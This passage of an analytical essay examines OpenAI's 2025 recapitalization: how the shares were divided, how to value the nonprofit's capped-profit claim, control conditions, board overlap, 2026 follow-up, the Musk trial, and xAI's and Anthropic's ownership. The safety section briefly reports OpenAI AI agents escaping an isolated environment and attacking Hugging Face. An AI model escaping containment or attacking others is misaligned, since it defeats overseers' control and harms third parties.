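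OpenAI still intended to remove the caps, so the nonprofit would keep much of its control but lose its claim on the largest profits. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Taylor told reporters that the corporation would have its own board, appointed by the nonprofit, and that the two boards would at first have the same members.

The investors affected by the profit caps had a lot of bargaining power. Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the caps, and OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement. The nonprofit could not threaten to invest elsewhere. Its only real threat was to refuse the deal, and its directors also oversaw the company that needed the money.

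Later in the talks, the stake under discussion was $100 billion. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen asked both attorneys general to reject that too.

### What each side received

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. It exchanged all the old claims for ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC, the new public benefit corporation, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the main division of the shares, and The National Law Review gives the employees' part. The dollar figures are based on the $500 billion valuation at which staff had just sold shares.

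| Holder | Share of the company | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% | about $135 billion |
| Current and former employees | about 26% | about $130 billion |
| Other investors | about 21% | about $105 billion |

OpenAI's employees together received about as much as the charity did. At Health Net in 1992, the foundation got 80% of the shares and the managers 20%.

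Microsoft had invested $11.6 billion by then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Under the 2023 terms, it could have collected at most $105 billion, or about $126 billion if the caps had risen by a reported 20% in 2025. Its new shares were already worth $135 billion, with no cap on further gains.

In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. But OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

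The warrant gives the foundation a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The number of shares increases with the price above that level, but OpenAI has not disclosed by how much. At today's share count, a tenfold price would value the company at $5 trillion. If OpenAI increases its share count by 50% to raise money, the company would have to be worth $7.5 trillion. If it grew to $4 trillion, the foundation would get no additional shares in either case.

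### Why the claim above the caps is hard to price

The nonprofit's residual claim worked much like a stock option, and its value depended mainly on the chance of OpenAI's enormous success, which nobody can estimate well.

As an illustration, suppose OpenAI turns out to be worth $300 billion or, with probability p, $10 trillion, and the caps total $500 billion. In the first case, the investors and staff take everything. In the second, the nonprofit gets the $9.5 trillion above the caps, so its claim is worth p × $9.5 trillion today. The alternative, 26% of the ordinary shares, is worth $78 billion in the first case and $2.6 trillion in the second, or $78 billion + p × $2.52 trillion on average. The example ignores the warrant, the time it takes to earn the money and the roughly 2% of profits that the nonprofit was due below the caps.

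| Chance of $10 trillion (p) | Average value of the company | Claim above the caps | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $349 billion | $48 billion | $91 billion |
| about 1.1% | $408 billion | $106 billion | $106 billion |
| 2% | $494 billion | $190 billion | $128 billion |
| 5% | $785 billion | $475 billion | $204 billion |

The shares and what the nonprofit was giving up are worth the same at a probability of about 1.1%. A cautious appraiser who put the chance at one in 200 would tell the nonprofit to take the shares, while one who put it at one in 20 would value them at less than half of what the nonprofit was giving up. No evidence could show which appraiser was right.

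In the 5% case, a warrant could close the gap, but it would have to bring the nonprofit another $5.4 trillion, more than half the company's value, if the company reached $10 trillion.

It might seem that the market could settle the matter, since buyers in October 2025 paid a price based on $500 billion. But the price is an average over good and bad outcomes, and the same average can come from very different prospects. If the caps total $500 billion, the nonprofit's claim varies like this:

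| What buyers expect | Value of the company | Claim above the caps | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances of $300 billion and $700 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion |
| 2.06% chance of $10 trillion, otherwise $300 billion | $500 billion | $196 billion | $130 billion |
| 5% chance of $10 trillion, otherwise nothing | $500 billion | $475 billion | $130 billion |

The total of the caps also matters because, given the company's value, it sets a minimum value for the nonprofit's claim without any forecast. A capped claim can never be worth more than its cap. *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) describes a company whose various investors were entitled to different cash flows from its future profits, so an outsider can only estimate the total. Levine's estimate was $272 billion. If that is right and the whole company is worth $500 billion, the investors'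 and staff's claims are worth at most $272 billion, and the nonprofit's claim is worth at least $228 billion.

By this reasoning, 26% of the shares was too little if the caps totaled less than $370 billion. The 2023 deal documents imply caps of about $255 billion for the main groups. But OpenAI had since raised tens of billions of dollars on terms it hasn't published, and Zvi thinks Levine's estimate was too low even when he made it.

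The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would have been worth $500 billion with the caps in place. It would probably have been worth less, because some investors had refused to invest on those terms. At a value of $400 billion, the nonprofit's minimum falls to $128 billion on Levine's figure, almost exactly what it got.

### Who did the valuing

OpenAI says the foundation's directors had independent financial advisers but doesn't name them. The directors approved the terms unanimously. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as her financial adviser and the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman. California's memorandum mentions advisers to Bonta without naming them, and 80,000 Hours says both attorneys general used their own financial experts to confirm that the deal was fair to the nonprofit.

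OpenAI published the results of this work, the 26% and the $130 billion, but not the reasoning behind them. Neither Delaware's announcement nor the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives a value for the old claim or a method for calculating one, though Delaware's lists the nonprofit's fair financial treatment among Jennings's three aims. In the memorandum, Bonta agrees not to object, relying on OpenAI's representations, including that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. His promise lapses if OpenAI left out any material facts.

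A regulator who has checked the figures with his own experts can reasonably rely on OpenAI in this way, and doing so gives OpenAI a strong reason not to mislead him. But it doesn't let anyone else check the figures. Maryland's report on CareFirst, by contrast, let outsiders see why the commissioner thought the offer was too low. Nobody outside OpenAI's negotiations can say what probability of great success the advisers used, or whether they used one.

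The secrecy had some justification. A published valuation would have revealed OpenAI's forecasts to its competitors, and the total of the caps is commercially sensitive in a private company. These reasons are much weaker now that the exchange is complete and the caps no longer exist. OpenAI could publish the former total of the caps without harming anyone's bargaining position.

### Did the nonprofit get enough?

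The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Zvi quotes, argued that the nonprofit had been entitled to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows and gave up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". Zvi puts the loss above $250 billion and considers $500 billion plausible. Critics could cite OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who had said that if the company succeeded, all but a fraction of the value would go back to the world.

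A loss of $250 billion would mean that the old claim was worth about $380 billion, or 76% of the company, and that the claims of Microsoft, the other investors and the staff were together worth only $120 billion. This is possible if nearly all of OpenAI's value lies in a small chance of spectacular success, as in the last row of the table above. The founders had described the company this way, so the critics are only asking OpenAI to apply its own forecasts to the nonprofit's claim. But buyers who saw a serious chance of OpenAI becoming just another very large technology company would estimate a much smaller loss, or none.

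Zvi also argues, without relying on any forecast, that although new investors may well have insisted on uncapped shares, this was no reason to lift the caps on money that Microsoft and others had already invested. The nonprofit could have sold uncapped shares to newcomers and kept its claim to returns above the old caps. Some earlier investors might have had a right to a refund if the restructuring failed, but Zvi answers that those who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion were unlikely to want one when their stakes were worth far more.

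That seems right for the refunds but less convincing for Microsoft, which had to get something because OpenAI needed its agreement. Employees had no comparable veto, although OpenAI could reasonably worry that they would leave if only newcomers received uncapped shares. Even so, the nonprofit could have given up its claim on employees' units in stages, or in return for more shares.

OpenAI defended the exchange mainly by pointing to what the nonprofit could do with the money. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The old claim paid nothing until OpenAI had made hundreds of billions of dollars in profit, and Taylor told the court in 2026 that the company was still "decidedly not profitable". The foundation can sell ordinary shares much sooner, and according to Lopatto, Taylor testified that it had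 done so to pay for research, including work on Alzheimer's disease. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society against the risks of AI, but did not say when it would spend the money.

A discount for these advantages is reasonable. If the old claim was worth $196 billion, as in the middle row of the table, accepting $130 billion in shares is a discount of about a third. Many charities would accept such a discount on an asset that they could not easily sell and might not pay for decades, especially with a warrant on top. A discount of almost three-quarters, as in the last row, would be hard to justify. The nonprofit could also have tried to raise cash by selling only part of the claim. Charities are allowed to do this, and investors who believed in OpenAI's prospects would presumably have paid something for a share of the profits above the caps.

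OpenAI also argued that the restructuring would make the company more valuable. Two of its executives, Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam, made this case to users that week, saying a for-profit could raise enough capital for "AI's next advances", according to OpenAI. A smaller share of a more successful company can be worth more, as it was for Health Net's foundation.

In the illustrative example, if the chance of reaching $10 trillion was 2% under the old structure, the nonprofit's claim was worth $190 billion. To make 26% of the shares worth as much, the restructuring would have to raise that chance to about 4.4%. If the chance was already 5%, it would have to rise to nearly 16%. OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing power, so more capital might double a 2% chance, but it's hard to believe it would triple a 5% chance.

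There was also a less flattering case for the deal. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit lawyer at UCLA, thought the nonprofit might already have lost control, and that perhaps the best it could hope for was to "take the money and run", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. After the staff revolt of November 2023, the nonprofit's claim was worth less than the same contract would be between equals, because it depended on the nonprofit standing up to the company for decades. OpenAI could also have renegotiated the caps again. This probably best explains why the directors accepted the terms, but it doesn't make the terms fair. The company's own managers and staff had helped reduce the value of the claim, and a buyer shouldn't get a lower price for having weakened the seller.

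Whitmer calls the deal clearly better than the December plan, finds it harder to call it great compared with the structure it replaced, and thinks it is "just a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been.

On the public evidence, the nonprofit probably gave up more financial value than it received, though not necessarily by the hundreds of billions that the critics allege. Knowing the total of the caps would narrow the range of estimates the most.

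### The conditions on control

The attorneys general each agreed, on certain conditions, not to object to the deal, but they did not approve it outright. Not For Private Gain counts 20 conditions. California's memorandum is a contract, and either side can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The foundation holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also lets it remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create other shares that can elect directors, apart from some exceptions for acquisitions. Health Net's foundation had a much larger stake but no part in electing the directors.

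Not For Private Gain reports that the foundation shares the power to remove directors with shareholders, who can do it by a two-thirds vote but can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it, including Microsoft's. If the foundation sold half of its stake to pay for grants, that figure would drop to about 77%. So the more shares it sells to fund grants, the easier it becomes for investors to remove a director who puts the mission first, though the foundation could still appoint the replacement.

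The foundation keeps control only as long as it holds the Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give that stock up. Zvi asks what would happen if Altman wanted the board to do so.

The nonprofit also lost its role in governing AGI. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's license had excluded AGI. Now the company can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to 80,000 Hours. Whitmer and his colleagues call this a "poignant loss".

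### Safety decisions

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations normally balance their mission against shareholders' financial interests. This rule doesn't cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval. The settlements of 1992–1996 contained nothing similar.

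The committee has four members. When Whitmer described it in November 2025, all of them were part-time volunteers, and they had no permanent staff of their own. They might have to delay a product worth billions of dollars at a company with thousands of employees. A board resolution of September 2024 sets out their powers, but it is not public. They can get help, because the company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its staff, research and models without charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

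Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, because it pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. The danger is real but probably modest. By OpenAI's description, the payoff depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so rushing out one model in 2026 would do little for the warrant. The foundation's ordinary shares create a more immediate temptation, because a delay could lower the value of its $130 billion stake the same day.

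### Independent directors

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets this test. Critics point out that some directors whom OpenAI considers independent have ties to it through other businesses.

The bigger weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors on both boards had to take annual training in keeping their two roles separate. California had been stricter with Blue Cross, whose larger foundation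 had to have a majority of new, independent directors.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He does not mention that the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but that decision lasted five days, and its failure supports his wider point. If most of the directors who supervise the company also run it, they have to be willing to overrule their own decisions.

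### Notice of changes

The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the rights of its Class N stock or a move of either headquarters out of the state. He can hire experts to review the change and charge the nonprofit for them. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet with his office every quarter. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

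California's list of actions that require the 21-day notice doesn't include selling the foundation's ordinary shares. The foundation could therefore gradually reduce its 26% stake without giving notice, as long as it kept the Class N stock.

Advance notice lets an attorney general go to court before a change takes effect, but it doesn't let him veto the change. The Blue Cross settlement did give the attorney general a veto over changes to the smaller foundation's key rules.

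## OpenAI, 2026: whether the conditions hold

The attorneys general let OpenAI's recapitalization go ahead in October 2025 on conditions that were meant to keep the nonprofit in charge. A year later the foundation was the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. OpenAI had met the only condition with a one-year deadline, which required a second director who sat only on the foundation's board. Critics accept this but think OpenAI has missed the purpose of the agreement.

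### The foundation's first accounts

The New York Times obtained the foundation's tax return for 2025, the first since the exchange, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. The foundation started the year with about $14 million. At the end of December it held about $140.2 billion of shares in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion, a total of $167 billion.

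The increase doesn't measure what the nonprofit gained from the exchange, because its old accounts put almost no value on its control of OpenAI or on its claim to profits above the caps. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax data, lists net assets of $14.0 million at the end of 2024, shortly after investors valued the company at $157 billion.

The $26.8 billion is presumably the value of the warrant, which OpenAI left out when it put the foundation's stake at $130 billion. If the warrant was already worth that much in October, the nonprofit received about $157 billion for its old claim. If the old claim was worth $196 billion, the nonprofit gave up a fifth of it, instead of the third it would have given up without the warrant. If the old claim was worth $475 billion, the nonprofit still gave up two-thirds of it. But the warrant's value depends on a forecast of OpenAI's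 share price in 2040, so outsiders can't check it any better than they could check the value of the old claim.

The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets at the end of the year. Nearly all of the money went to 208 nonprofits in a single set of awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The California Wellness Foundation, which the Health Net conversion created, gives slightly more each year from assets of $1 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to the OpenAI Foundation, which had held its shares for only two months by the end of 2025.

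Spending rose in 2026. The foundation pledged $1 billion in March (Fortune, 2026), after an advisory board recommended a significant increase. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. Its community fund, which made the 2025 awards, accounts for little of this. Inside Philanthropy (2026) lists $9.5 million from the fund in June and plans for another $50 million later in the year.

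At $1 billion a year, the foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has promised. A private foundation of this size would generally have to pay out 5% of its assets, or more than $8 billion a year. It would also face a near-total ban on business dealings with its own insiders and a limit on how much of a company it could own. These rules don't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity, for reasons Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*.

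Taylor, the chairman of both boards, had defended the exchange as a way to get the nonprofit its money before AGI arrives. If that is why the foundation holds ordinary shares, it ought to sell them fairly quickly, though a charity that expects its shares to keep rising could otherwise reasonably wait and give more later. The foundation should be able to find buyers, since employees sold $6.6 billion of their own shares in October 2025.

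### A smaller share of a larger company

The foundation's 26% stake has shrunk because OpenAI keeps issuing shares to new investors. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion, according to CTech. If that valuation included the new money, the new investors received 14.3% of the company and the foundation's stake fell to 22.3%. OpenAI valued the foundation's stake after the round at more than $180 billion, which implies a share of at least 21%. New shares for staff, or rounding, could explain the difference.

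In November, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). A round this small relative to the valuation hardly changes anyone's percentage stake.

| Date | Value of the company | Foundation's share | Value of its shares, without the warrant |
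|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| December 2025 | about $540 billion | 26% | $140 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 21–22% | over $180 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 21–22% | $260–275 billion |

The December valuation is inferred from the tax return, assuming the foundation still held 26%. The November figures are estimates that ignore the shares the foundation has sold to pay for research.

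The value of the foundation's stake has therefore roughly doubled, even though its percentage fell. Its voting position is slightly weaker, because investors would now need about 85% of the other shares, instead of about 90%, to remove a company director against the foundation's wishes.

The warrant is also closer to paying out. Adjusted for the shares sold in the two rounds, the share price has already risen by a factor of about 2.1, so it now needs to grow by only about 12% a year, instead of 16.6%, to pass the tenfold mark.

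### Control without shares

The OpenAI Foundation could sell its whole 21–22% stake and still choose the company's directors, because that power comes from its separate Class N stock. In most companies, an owner who sells all his shares gives up his say in how the company is run.

Bracy and Aguilar (2026) argue in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that many investors would be surprised by this. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. The coalition asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to delay OpenAI's IPO or attach conditions to it until the company had fully disclosed the risks of its governance. One complaint is that the foundation has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term that the company's articles of incorporation do not define.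 Another is that the SEC has proposed to require less disclosure from companies that go public at high valuations.

To see the investors' risk, suppose the foundation's safety committee delays a model and the company loses $50 billion in value. With 21.5% of the shares, the foundation would lose almost $11 billion. If it had already sold its shares, it would lose nothing, and the other shareholders would bear the whole loss.

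A board without a financial stake has less reason to approve a dangerous model, which helps the charity's mission. But buyers who fear a controlling body with no money at stake will pay less for the shares, including the ones the foundation is selling.

Campaigners who want strong nonprofit control have a reason to warn investors about it. OpenAI has an interest in telling the attorneys general that the mission comes first and telling investors that the mission will not cost them much. In a prospectus, it would have to give a single account of the mission's priority and its cost to investors, and it could face lawsuits if that account was misleading.

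Bracy and Aguilar also write that OpenAI would be the first 501(c)(3) charity to take a company it controls public. That may be literally true, but Blue Cross of California did something similar with WellPoint in the 1990s, and that arrangement lasted only about three years.

### Nine directors on both boards

At first, every foundation director except Zico Kolter served on both boards. OpenAI defended this overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". It said that a second director would "transition" from serving on both boards to serving only on the foundation's.

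None of the existing directors made that move. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and US government adviser, as a new director. In July it had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors now help run the company they supervise, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published on the anniversary of the agreement.

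Christiano is arguably a better choice than a director who gave up a seat on the company's board, because he has no past company decisions to defend. But a majority of the foundation's board is six votes, so to overrule the company, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine shared directors to vote against a decision those directors had probably approved. If OpenAI had moved one of the original seven off the company's board and added nobody, six of the foundation's eight directors would have overlapped, or 75% instead of 82%.

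The directors' fees also came from outside the nonprofit. In 2024, Taylor and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, each received $140,000 from organizations related to the nonprofit and nothing from the nonprofit itself, according to ProPublica. Presumably the company paid them. The sums are modest, but the nonprofit could hardly have afforded them on that year's revenue of $691,000, though the foundation easily could now.

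### The report card and OpenAI's account

The *OpenAI Report Card* is probably by the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. It links to a court document stored in the same web account as the coalition's letter to the SEC, and it mentions a letter that "we" sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026. The coalition's members are not neutral, since many are nonprofits in the fields that the foundation funds. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

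OpenAI can answer that it agreed only to what the memorandum required. The foundation still chooses the company's board, and one more separate director has been added, as the memorandum required. If Bonta had wanted a majority of separate directors, he could have demanded it, as California did for the larger Blue Cross foundation. On this point, the critics are objecting to the terms he accepted.

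Their criticism of OpenAI's safety record is more serious but less precise. They write that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit's 2024 tax return does leave out safety, giving the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". But OpenAI had used those words elsewhere for years, and it would be hard to argue that a dangerous model benefits humanity.

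The critics also blame OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring. But by their own account, the closures took place over roughly two years, and some came in 2024, before the agreement existed. The most important closure is the latest, that of the Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI dissolved the team shortly before a group of the company's AI agents escaped from an isolated computing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident became public in July 2026.

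The attack exposed a limit of the conditions, because the safety committee's strongest power is to stop the release of a model, and these agents did their damage without any release. The committee also oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI, so the incident fell within its responsibilities. But supervising daily practice takes staff, and the memorandum requires the foundation to give the committee adequate resources. In November 2025, Whitmer and his colleagues doubted that a few part-time directors could do the job.

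OpenAI later disclosed several other incidents and asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for stricter rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary. Bonta's office has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It had already confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it was investigating OpenAI, though the subject of that inquiry isn't public. This is probably the most important test of the agreement, because Bonta's promise not to object to the recapitalization lapses if OpenAI left out material facts.

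### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its purpose and enriching themselves from a charity, and sought $150 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was involved, and that no ordinary nonprofit could have paid for the research.

The trial revealed that Greg Brockman had a stake worth nearly $30 billion, about a sixth as much as the foundation's holding was worth that spring. Court filings also showed that Altman had personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

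The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had misused charitable assets, whether Brockman was entitled to his stake, or whether 26% of the shares was a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim. The verdict does not stop the attorneys general from raising any of these questions, because they were not parties to the case.

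The reason for the verdict also shows why a gradual conversion is hard to challenge. OpenAI created its company in 2019, but the very large share sales by staff came only in 2024 and 2025. In 2019, a donor who objected to the structure could point to little insider gain. By the time insiders had made billions, it could be too late to challenge the structure that had made those gains possible. Health Net's managers could not benefit from delay this way, because a regulator had to approve their plan beforehand.

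### Directors with other investments

The stakes revealed at the trial suggest that insiders could gain regardless of OpenAI's share price. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, a director who owned 2% of the supplier would gain $20 million, while the foundation, which owns 21.5% of OpenAI, would lose $215 million.

According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which OpenAI lists as a partner.

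Nobody has shown that OpenAI overpaid any of these companies, so the critics' phrase "a pattern of self-dealing" goes further than the evidence. A company that needs huge amounts of chips and power will deal with many firms that technology investors own. Companies usually protect against self-dealing by having directors with no stake in a contract approve it. That protection is weaker at OpenAI, because the board decides which directors count as independent and its chairman has a conflict of his own. A congressional committee opened an investigation during the trial, and ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to look closely at Altman's dealings before any IPO.

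### Staff sales without a stock market

OpenAI's employees have continued to sell shares privately. In the October 2025 sale, they sold only about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion in shares that OpenAI had authorized, according to Barchart. An employee who kept shares worth $10 million in that sale would have about $21 million at the November 2026 valuation, assuming OpenAI issued new shares only to investors.

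In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought shares from its employees, at the $852 billion valuation. In the earlier sales, outside investors would have borne the loss if the price was too high. When OpenAI is the buyer, its remaining shareholders bear that loss, and the foundation bears more than a fifth of it.

In this case the price was probably too low. Within weeks, OpenAI was discussing a new round at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. If OpenAI bought $5 billion of shares in August, for example, they would have been worth about $7.3 billion at the November price. The foundation's part of that gain would be about $500 million. Executives who kept their shares also gained, at the expense of colleagues who sold. OpenAI may not have expected the higher price, but a company buying shares from its employees knows more than they do.

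A stock market listing would give employees and the foundation a public price. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to Grinstein (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a draft prospectus before investors can see it. On September 14, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it wanted to put safety and alignment first, as Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reports. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.)

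That reason is plausible after the Hugging Face attack, since public shareholders might make it harder to slow down, but it was probably not the only one. In June, before the attack became public, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was considering a delay because technology stocks were volatile. OpenAI could also still raise money privately, as it did in November.

The delay also postpones the public prospectus, which would normally list the directors' holdings and their dealings with the company and explain the rights attached to the Class N stock. Without a prospectus, the charity's tax returns are the main regular source on what it owns, and the figures for the end of 2025 came out 11 months later.

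## Anthropic and xAI, 2021–2026: mission companies owned by insiders from the start

Two attorneys general could ask what a charity received for its claim on OpenAI, while no official could ask this about Anthropic or xAI, which had never been charities and had no surplus to value. But the founders of both companies gave them a public purpose, which a company can lose without financial harm to anyone.

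Suppose investors would pay $1.5 trillion for a company bound to its purpose and $1.6 trillion for the same company without it. If a charity controls the company, a regulator can at least ask who should get the extra $100 billion. If the company has only ordinary owners, they can remove the purpose and keep all of it. The public then loses control over the company's conduct, but nobody records this as a loss because that control has no market price.

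### How xAI dropped its purpose

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By May 9, 2024, the company had dropped that status, according to Nevada's business records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its purpose. The change at xAI attracted little attention until August 2025.

By then xAI had merged with X, Musk's social network. SpaceX, his rocket company, took over the combined business in February 2026 and went public that June. Its shares opened 11% above the offer price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). People who had invested in xAI when it had a public purpose now held stock in SpaceX, which had no such purpose.

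The investors could have objected to the change but had little reason to, since they lost nothing by it. Laws like Nevada's generally require a two-thirds shareholder vote to end benefit status, and they let only shareholders and directors sue over the company's public purpose. Musk controlled xAI, users had no vote, and the state had no charitable assets to protect. OpenAI's restructuring took a year of talks with two attorneys general, while xAI needed only its owners' consent and a filing.

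The purpose may never have affected what xAI did, in which case losing it changed little. But controlling owners who can delete a company's purpose are restrained by it only while they agree with it.

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company is incorporated in Delaware, where the default rules are not much stricter. If the board proposes it, a simple majority of the voting shares can end public benefit status. In a listed company, shareholders who together own $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price, can sue to make the directors weigh the purpose against profit. But under Delaware law, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in that decision. Anthropic therefore needed something beyond the purpose clause, and in 2023 it created a trust that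 chooses directors.

### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It initially offered 980 million shares at $83 each, including 23.6 million sold by existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed the first day at $97.17, up 17%, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

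The table gives estimates of who owned what at the offer price, based on about 18 billion shares, including those that staff can still acquire through options.

| Holder | Value at $83 | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | $138 billion | 9% |
| Other staff | $232 billion | 15% |
| Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | 5% |
| Buyers in the offering | $94 billion | 6% |
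| Earlier investors and others | about $970 billion | 64% |

The staff figure comes from *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) and averages about $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. Novaknown's account of the prospectus supports it. Insiders other than the founders could sell 10% of their restricted shares, up to 315 million, as soon as trading began. They must therefore have held about 3.15 billion, worth $261 billion at the offer price, though that total includes consultants' shares.

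Anthropic's founders and staff together own about a quarter of the company, almost the same share as OpenAI's employees received in 2025. OpenAI's foundation received another quarter. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is a 5% fund that the company itself owns.

Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million and kept about 237 million shares. Their combined stock had been worth about $99 billion at the last private price, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The offer price was about 40% higher.

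Unlike managers at a converting thrift, Anthropic's founders stood to lose from a low offer price. Buyers of the new shares gained almost $16 billion on the first day at the expense of existing holders, including about $1.5 billion from the founders. It is less clear whether the $83 offer price was too low, because the shares closed at $81.91 on November 24 but traded above $90 three days later.

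### An option at $1.299 a share

In 2024, Anthropic gave its finance chief, Krishna Rao, an option to buy 14 million shares at $1.299 each (Rao 2026, *Form 4*). Company insiders must file a Form 4 with the SEC when they trade. Buying all the shares would cost $18.2 million, and they were worth $1.162 billion at the offer price, a gain of $1.144 billion.

Rao earned a quarter of the option in April 2025 and then one forty-eighth each month. By the listing he had earned 31 of the 48 parts, worth about $739 million after subtracting the price he had to pay for the shares. He would earn the rest, worth $405 million, if he stayed at Anthropic until April 2028. On November 27 he used the option to buy 830,000 shares for $1.1 million and sold them the same day for about $75 million.

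This gain differs from that of a thrift manager who bought part of a surplus at a discount. Anthropic had no surplus in 2024, and its value rose enormously afterwards, partly because of its staff's work. If the board set the option price too low, the other shareholders bore the loss. They knew when they invested that the company paid its staff in stock, and they have had little reason to complain so far.

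The option still gives its holder a strong interest in the share price. As granted, it gains $14 million in value for every dollar the price rises.

### Five classes of stock

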